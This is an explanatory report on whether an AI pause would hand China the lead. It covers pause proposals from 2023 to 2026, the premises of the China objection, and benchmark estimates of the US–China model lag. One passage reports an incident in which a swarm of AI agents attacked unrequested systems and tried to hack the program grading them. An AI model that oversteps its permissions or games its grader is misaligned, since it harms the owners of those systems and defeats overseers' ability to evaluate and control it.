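# Would an AI pause hand the lead to China? The geopolitical argument against stopping

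## What is an AI pause, and why does China come up whenever one is proposed?

An AI pause is a halt to making the most capable AI models more capable, for a fixed time or until developers meet some condition, such as passing a safety test. Researchers, a few politicians and some of the people who build these models have periodically asked for one since 2023, mostly because they fear that companies will build something they cannot control. A common reply, the China objection, is that if democracies pause, China or another rival will reach superintelligence first. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of pause proposed, and people in this debate use terms like "pause" loosely.

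### The vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic's newest Claude model and OpenAI's newest GPT model are current examples. The model behind the first ChatGPT was at the frontier in 2022 but is now far behind it.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about 300,000 years to do that many. In a policy paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models, and its importance is why arguments about China so often become arguments about chips.

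Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Exceeding them in one field is not enough. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith pointed to an open problem in mathematics that AI had just solved after the best human mathematicians had failed at it for almost a century. A superintelligent system could do that and also outclass the best chemists, trial lawyers and military planners.

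The self-improvement threshold is the point at which AI does most of the work of building better AI, so progress may speed up sharply. At a company that had reached it, AI agents would think up and run the experiments and train the next model, while the human staff mostly read the results. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement.

A lead is the time between one side reaching a level of capability and the other side matching it. If an American company finished a model in January and a Chinese company matched it in August, the American lead, or the Chinese lag, would be seven months.

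OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Pacing is milder than a pause because it slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. A rule that made companies wait two months before letting a new model work on its successor would be pacing, since they could go on training in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, states in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the best-known case for slowing down, that pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress.

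Who stops also matters. In a unilateral pause, one state, alone or with its allies, stops while rivals remain free to continue. In a verified mutual pause, the rivals stop together and each can check that the others have stopped.

### Why the proposals now aim at self-improvement

The first calls for a pause set the limit at the strength of a particular model. Recent ones focus more on AI that builds AI, because that has begun to happen. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at the big AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line. People still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. But by September, Amodei reported that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He runs one of these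 companies, so he can see its internal results, but he also has a product to sell. Still, he gives the speed-up as a reason to slow his own industry down, so he is probably not reporting it to advertise.

He fears that the process could move faster than anyone's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. People who worry about China see the same moment as one when a lead may matter more than it did before.

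A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead and both countries improve their models at the same speed. The gap stays at six months' worth of progress. Now suppose the leader crosses the self-improvement threshold and its research runs three times as fast. By the time the rival crosses six months later, the leader has made eighteen months' worth of progress at the old speed, so the gap in capability has tripled even though the lead is still six months on the calendar. The threefold speedup is an assumption, and the gap would widen less if a shortage of chips or slow experiments held the research back. But anyone who finds this scenario roughly plausible will be very reluctant to give up months just before the threshold.

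That is also where people who fear losing control of AI are most eager to stop, because there may be little time afterwards to correct a mistake. This coincidence is much of the reason the debate is so heated.

### From the 2023 letter to the autumn of 2026

The first widely noticed call for a pause came in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter, which Elon Musk signed, asked for a verifiable pause that would include all the key actors, and so in principle Chinese laboratories too. No major laboratory paused. Critics argued that China would not stop, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the six-month pause, saying it would simply benefit China.

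A second objection at the time was unrelated to China. Amodei recalls asking what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and he compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system reliably pursues what its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has since dropped this objection and now argues that current models can teach researchers so much about what goes wrong that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

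Over the next three years, many of the most prominent warnings came from people leaving AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google in 2023 over safety fears, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, saying the company was not pursuing superintelligence responsibly. Smith, who recounts these departures, adds that the worry extended beyond a few dissenters. He cites Grace and colleagues' survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

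Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety charter contained a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. The company then removed the pledge, The Straits Times reports, arguing that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. People who oppose a pause because of China make the same argument about countries.

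In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei calls this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after OpenAI and a company that hosts AI models. At the end of July, more than 1,000 tech workers, including Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI.

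On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He wrote on X that both companies were racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful about agreements among American laboratories, but he thought preventing a global race would be harder and might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, which is a pause in the strict sense.

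Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and conceded that his company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, described such people as trapped, because they believe the risk is real but also believe that whoever stops alone gives the lead to the competitor who worries least.

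A government can free its own companies from that trap by binding them all on the same day, but it has no such power over companies in another country. A law that ended the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave the rivalry between the United States and China unchanged, which is why China comes up whichever kind of pause is proposed.

Amodei's essay of 12 September also proposes steps that widen from individual companies to governments. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately without waiting for others. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

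Amodei's competitors endorsed his call for pacing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that the subject had occupied OpenAI for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). Altman also promised to accept embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, also agreed. Amodei had not asked for a pause, though much of the debate that followed proceeded as if he had.

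Washington was less receptive. When a reporter asked President Donald Trump on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, allowed for "some guardrails" but also did not want to lose the American edge (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). But that same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington later in September, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. On 26 September, just after the summit, Trump said that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes"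 (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

### The White House Accord and Amodei's second essay

Three days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence", so the accord is about the frontier models that companies train and deploy now, not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

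Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
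2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord creates no legal duty for now, but its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Nothing in the four layers caps how capable a model may become or how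 quickly a company may build the next one, so a company could comply fully and still cross the self-improvement threshold without slowing down.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a federal law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, so that AI could not fully take over the work of improving itself, and pace the frontier as a whole. Michael Parekh (2026) explained in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic had already put a short waiting period on its own use of new models to improve later ones. Amodei still opposed stopping altogether. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

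The most prominent advocate of slowing down invokes China as a reason not to stop, and the president invokes it as a reason not to slow down at all. The proposals vary a great deal. The 2023 letter asked every laboratory to pause for six months, Sanders and Casar want a suspension under American law with no fixed end, and Coxon raised the idea of a temporary ban to head off a global race. A halt that binds only American companies appears to give Chinese companies time to catch up, whereas one that binds both countries might give neither an advantage, provided each could tell whether the other was complying.

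## What does the argument claim, step by step?

The China objection needs seven premises to get from "China would not stop" to "America should not pause", and people who accept the conclusion often have only two or three of them in mind.

1. The American lead over China is short.
2. A pause stops the leader but not the rival.
3. The rival can cross the self-improvement threshold alone, even if the leader has stopped producing new models to learn from.
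4. The rival would choose to cross it.
5. Whoever crosses first gains lasting power over everyone else.
6. A world in which the rival holds that power is worse than the risk of continuing, which includes the risk of losing control of AI.
7. No enforceable mutual halt is available.

The first four steps lead to the prediction that China would reach superintelligence first if the United States paused. The other three are needed to conclude that the United States should not pause, so someone can accept the prediction and still reject that conclusion.

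### What falls with each premise

If the lead is long, a pause shorter than the lead would still leave the United States ahead when it ended, so the objection would hold only against longer pauses. People also disagree about how to measure the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is a lead of several years in compute, not a few months in research, and that the United States could therefore slow down without losing its lead.

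If the rival slows when the leader does, perhaps because it had been copying the leader's models, a six-month pause shortens the lead by less than six months. This weakens the objection to a pause but doesn't refute it.

If China cannot cross the threshold alone, the prediction fails. Chinese companies might match today's best American models, which would matter commercially and militarily, but they would get no further, and the United States could wait at the threshold indefinitely. *America First* points out that the supposed need for global coordination depends on China being able to overtake the United States, and asks whether the United States could pace AI by itself. The prediction also fails if China could cross the threshold but does not want to, though this is less reassuring because a government can change its intentions faster than it can build chip factories.

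*Counter considerations on AI arms races* first challenges the premise about lasting power. That premise depends on whether any AI could give a superpower what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". If not, coming second means being behind for a while, as the Soviet Union was for four years after the first American atomic bomb. That could still be dangerous, but it would hardly justify accepting a large risk of losing control of AI.

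Even if all of this is true, a pause could still be right, because continuing might be worse. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it, has no reason to prefer that Americans build it. If an enforceable mutual halt is available, the objection applies only to a unilateral pause, and the sensible advice is to negotiate.

The argument does not need every premise to be certain. If each of the first five has an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. A one-in-three chance of permanent domination by a rival is a serious risk, but it is far from the certainty politicians usually claim. It also has to be compared with the chance that China wins even without a pause, and with any risk of catastrophe a pause would remove.

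### The strong version: any slowdown loses

In the strong version of the argument, the US lead over China is so short and the prize so large that the United States cannot risk slowing down at all. President Trump summarized this version in September, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". According to the Associated Press, he also suggested that winning would itself help with the technology's risks. Within days, he was describing the push to slow down as a conspiracy that benefits China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

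House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN's Jake Tapper that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. Two days later Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". But in the same remarks he said of the AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should" (Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026)). These positions are hard to reconcile, because a three-month delay would help China just as much if the companies chose it as if Congress ordered it. Johnson may mainly object to government control, and cite China because it is the most persuasive reason available.

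Some commentators apply the strong version to Amodei's milder proposal. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on which everyone else builds. Leavy thinks pacing threatens both, because Amodei's plan calls for models that their owners can pull back, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. This adds a second race to the objection, and Leavy says China already leads it. If the United States lost that race, it would lose customers and influence, but China would not necessarily reach superintelligence first.

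The strong version is weakest in its use of the word "any". The United States kept its lead when OpenAI halted training for two weeks in August, although other American companies carried on. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. This is a blogger's rough estimate and doesn't cover a pause, but it is a reason to judge testing and audits separately from a halt. Moving fast can also waste time. Parrack notes that OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which a steadier pace might have saved.

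### The moderate version: slow down, but only within the lead

Amodei accepts most of the same premises but reaches a different conclusion. In his first essay on pacing, he argues that democracies can slow AI development only by the lead that American companies hold over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Bauschard (2026) examines this rule in *The Race to What?*.

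Under this rule, American companies with a seven-month lead could take up to seven months longer to reach the self-improvement threshold than they otherwise would, and at worst they would arrive level with China. They would presumably use less than the full lead, since nobody knows its exact size. Anything that holds China back gives them more time, which is why Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers people who raise China by saying that there are other ways to restrain it, that the worry has to be balanced against safety, and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

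Amodei says that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" because Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, calls this an "incomplete link chain". Someone still has to find the minerals, run the factories and train the military units needed to turn a better model into a drone force, and a lead in one capability might vanish with the next model release. Amodei could reply that sufficiently capable AI would speed up all of those steps, but then his case depends on how much it would speed them up and how soon.

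In his second essay, Amodei also writes that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So even he doesn't think China is a reason to continue under all circumstances. His case depends heavily on the sixth premise, that the risk of going on is smaller than the danger of a Chinese lead. He supports that premise with his confidence that careful developers can make the risk very small.

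Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is harder to classify. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, which fits the strong version of the argument (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But in early October, when an interviewer asked about AI executives who warn that they could lose control of their models, he said "they should slow down" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He described the goal as "safe acceleration" and said that government reviews of new models are voluntary for now, but that officials could still step in if a company ignored safety warnings.

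In the same interview he insisted that "We cannot lose our lead", because the United States would then lose leverage in its negotiations with China (International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026)). A lead that provides leverage is worth something even if nobody ever gains decisive power from AI. On balance Bessent belongs with the moderates, because he thinks losing would be catastrophic but evidently doesn't think every slowdown means losing. Unlike Amodei, he leaves the slowing to the companies and sets no limit on how much they slow down.

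### The third version: a closer race leaves less time for safety

The third version should appeal most to people who fear AI itself. It assumes only that two developers in a close race will both cut corners, not that China is worse than the United States at anything.

Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead of its rival and two years away from the self-improvement threshold. If it keeps going, it reaches the threshold with its twelve-month lead intact. It can use that time to test its most dangerous systems, or stop for most of a year, without falling behind. If it pauses for six months now and the rival does not, it reaches the threshold with a lead of only six months. The early pause adds six months of research on weaker models but gives up six months of research on the models people fear. If the later research would have done more to reduce risk, the pause has raised the risk.

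Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this claim central to his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*. He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", which is the usual reason to want to be first. He added that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too". He thought the danger would be greatest in a tight race, where each side neglects safety for fear that the other will get there first, and that only a comfortable lead for the democracies would leave a margin for error.

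Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, partly for reasons of this kind. Belrose expected countries outside the pause to invest more, hoping to get ahead, and the least cautious researchers to move there or work for them remotely. Progress abroad would then set a deadline for ending the pause. Chips would also keep improving. If their performance for a given price doubled every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, computing power would be sixteen times cheaper after a ten-year pause, and capabilities could jump just when researchers most needed them to rise gradually. Belrose wrote when GPT-4 was the best model available and was fairly optimistic about alignment, though the point about rivals and deadlines does not depend on that optimism.

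The mechanism can fail in several ways. During a pause, the rival might get so far ahead that it has time to be careful. It might also relax once nobody is chasing it, or slow down because it has less to copy. A defender of the third version can accept these possibilities and still expect the gap to close on average. The slowdown from having less to copy may also come mostly early on, when a delay does less good.

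This version of the argument concerns when to pause and whether to do so alone. Someone who accepts it can still want an international agreement, just as someone can favour treaties that shrink nuclear arsenals without wanting NATO to scrap all its weapons tomorrow. It also doesn't justify never slowing down, because a lead improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. On this view, the leader should use the time it has saved when it nears the threshold.

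The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, shares the fear but wants to act in the opposite order. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, the United States would resume only if negotiation fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

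The two sides differ mainly over how much time safety needs. If Amodei is right that a year or two would make a large difference, every month of lead is valuable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. If Lifland is right, the lead would run out long before the work was done even if the US preserved all of it, and using some of it to get an agreement makes much more sense. An early pause that brings no agreement would still do the harm that Aschenbrenner feared.

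### Who profits from the argument

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the moderate version. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that binds everyone could help keep the leading company in front. Tighter limits on chips and distillation would hold back Chinese competitors that sell similar abilities more cheaply. A policy paper by Anthropic urges democracies not to "make it easier for the CCP to catch up". Following that advice would be good for Anthropic's business whether or not it is good for the world.

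*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua as saying, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma attributes both the call to slow down and the refusal of a moratorium to a wish to protect American dominance. But that motive would explain either policy equally well, so it can't show which is right. Chinese state media also have an interest in making export controls look like protectionism.

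Most of the premises concern things that people without a commercial interest can investigate, such as how many chips China has, how its models perform and what its government does. The companies' commercial interest matters more when only they can see the evidence. If Anthropic or OpenAI reports that its unreleased models are close to improving themselves, outsiders have little evidence to check the claim against, and a company about to sell shares has reasons both to impress investors and to reassure them.

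## How far behind American AI models are Chinese ones?

The best publicly available Chinese models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. The first premise of the China objection, that the American lead is short, is therefore true if "short" means less than a year. But published estimates range from a few weeks to a year, so a four-month pause would be shorter than the lead by some estimates and longer by others.

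### How to turn a score into months

Researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems in fields such as programming, mathematics and science. To measure the lag, they find the first American model that did at least as well as the best Chinese model, and count the time between the two releases.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the companies that own them. The scores came from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach that level, on 1 September.

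The lag depends on which dates are compared. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October, and counting to that day gives 52 days. Raschka also counted to 3 December, when Kimi still led the open-weight models, and got 93 days. The 64-day figure measures how late Kimi was, while the 93-day figure measures how old the best open-weight capability had become by December. If nobody publishes a better open-weight model before 1 March, the second figure will reach six months without any Chinese company having got worse. The lag is therefore at a low point on release day and grows afterwards.

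### The current estimates

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a year older, scores 130. Every model that has led the index since 2023 has been American.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, scored GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 (CAISI, 2026). It used a method from school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference: p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's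 odds on any given task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI's latest full evaluation of a Chinese model, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), found GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025.

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which tends to favour Chinese models more. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched each leading open-weight model with the first closed model that had the same score on this index. Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the index in October above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 4 December, Kimi was about 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

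METR, a group that evaluates AI, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reports that the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the closed models' limit doubles every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling (log₂ 1.74 ≈ 0.8), so the open models lag by about 0.8 × 5.5 = 4.4 months.

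| Estimate | Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
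| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open and closed models, task length | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | November and December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Two other figures often come up in the same debate. The 3 percent gap is a difference in scores, not time, and "up to nine months" is a forecast.

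### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models range from about two months to eight. By yaroslavvb's count, it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 after 2.2 months. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report also imply a gap of about two months. CAISI tested the model and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

Much of the difference comes from tests that developers could not practise on. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, tests whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on it and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, they scored 75 and 90 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored less than two points apart. Public problems leak into training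 data, and companies work on the tests that customers look at. American companies have the same incentive, so this explains the pattern only if Chinese developers focus on public tests more or if their models do worse on unfamiliar work.

The Decoder, a news site, suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points out that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap where CAISI shows a widening one. Outsiders also can't check PortBench. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, and its politics can't easily explain why a separate analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same split with different tests. Open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones.

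The lag also differs by skill. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, found that open models had been catching up on the Intelligence Index since the summer of 2024, and that much of the improvement was in coding. But when Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag barely changed from just under five months.

The gap between Chinese and American models was largest in hacking last summer. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's general ranking, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which British and American government testers published that month, it scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3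 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Franzen lists software security among the strengths of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap had probably narrowed a good deal by October.

Many of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* presents Mozilla's figure for open models as a figure for Chinese models. The article also mentions that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy. The difference matters little today because the leading open-weight model is Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the leading closed models when it came out on 1 December, by Raschka's count.

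In earlier years, using open models to measure China's lag would have been a mistake, because the leading ones were American. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 as the first open model to approach the frontier, and in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind. A study limited to open weights could also make China look further behind than it is, because some Chinese companies keep models closed. Such a study would miss Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for example, which the company offered only through its own service.

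The 3 percent figure is the performance gap after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, as cited in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Converting a percentage gap into time requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. A 3 percent gap is one month if the leading score rises by 3 percent a month, but six months if that rise takes half a year. On the Progress Index in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368, an 8 percent gap that corresponded to three months.

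A percentage also depends heavily on the choice of tests. China Daily reports that Stanford's AI Index put the American advantage at 2.7 percent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. Easy tests also shrink the gap, because two models that both score above 90 percent can't be far apart. For the China objection, the useful measure of the gap is time, which scaling01 also uses in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

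### When will a Chinese model match today's best?

If Chinese models are six months behind American ones, they will match today's best American model six months from now only if both countries keep improving at the same steady pace.

CAISI's July assessment included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available credit, GPT-5.5 earned 41 percent, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent. On hacking overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

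China took about four months to match Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean it would match Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic built it. When an American company makes a leap, this measure of the lag doesn't change that day, because the best Chinese model still matches the same older American one. But the wait for the next match may have become much longer. Kimi K3.1 Pro could also equal Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index and still be worse than Mythos Preview at the capability that made Mythos Preview alarming.

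The follower can also speed up. In Mozilla's data, the task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If that continued, open models would reach the closed models' September level in about three months (0.8 × 3.9), not 4.4. Such extrapolation is risky. In a June 2026 blog post, Dborin drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, and it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result, and on 3 December Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind, though on a different index.

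In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months", citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese companies. He could turn out to be right, but he was predicting that the lag would grow. Quoting nine months as the current American lead roughly triples Raschka's measurement.

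### Models that companies have not released

All these estimates use the date a company releases a model, but the company has the model before then. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lead is the measured lag, plus the time the American company held back its model, minus the time the Chinese company held back its own. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it and its Chinese rival waits one month, a measured lag of four months means a real lead of six.

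According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and gave customers access on 16 April 2025. Measuring from the presentation rather than the release adds nearly four months to the lag of any Chinese model that later matched o3, assuming the version OpenAI presented was as good as the one it released.

The internal lead is probably the one that matters for the China objection, because a company would cross the self-improvement threshold using models in its own data centers, perhaps months before the public saw them. The more useful a model is for AI research, the stronger the reasons to keep it in-house for a while.

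Much less is known about what Chinese companies hold back. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after unveiling it, but may have used the model internally before then. Companies that win customers through openness have a reason to publish quickly, which would make the correction for held-back models larger on the American side. The Chinese government or military could also have models that nobody outside has tested. If Chinese companies started to keep their best work secret, the measured lag would grow even if the real one didn't, and Americans might feel safer than they were.

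### The trend since 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). That estimate was probably too high, at least for the models themselves, because Epoch AI's index shows no gap longer than 14 months since 2023.

The lag then fell quickly. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1, which came out a month later, 130 days behind. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around that time.

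Chinese progress stalled in the second half of 2025. Four models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released in those months all scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. Over the same period, the top American score rose from 147 with xAI's Grok 4 to 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. By December, China was nearly eight months behind on this measure.

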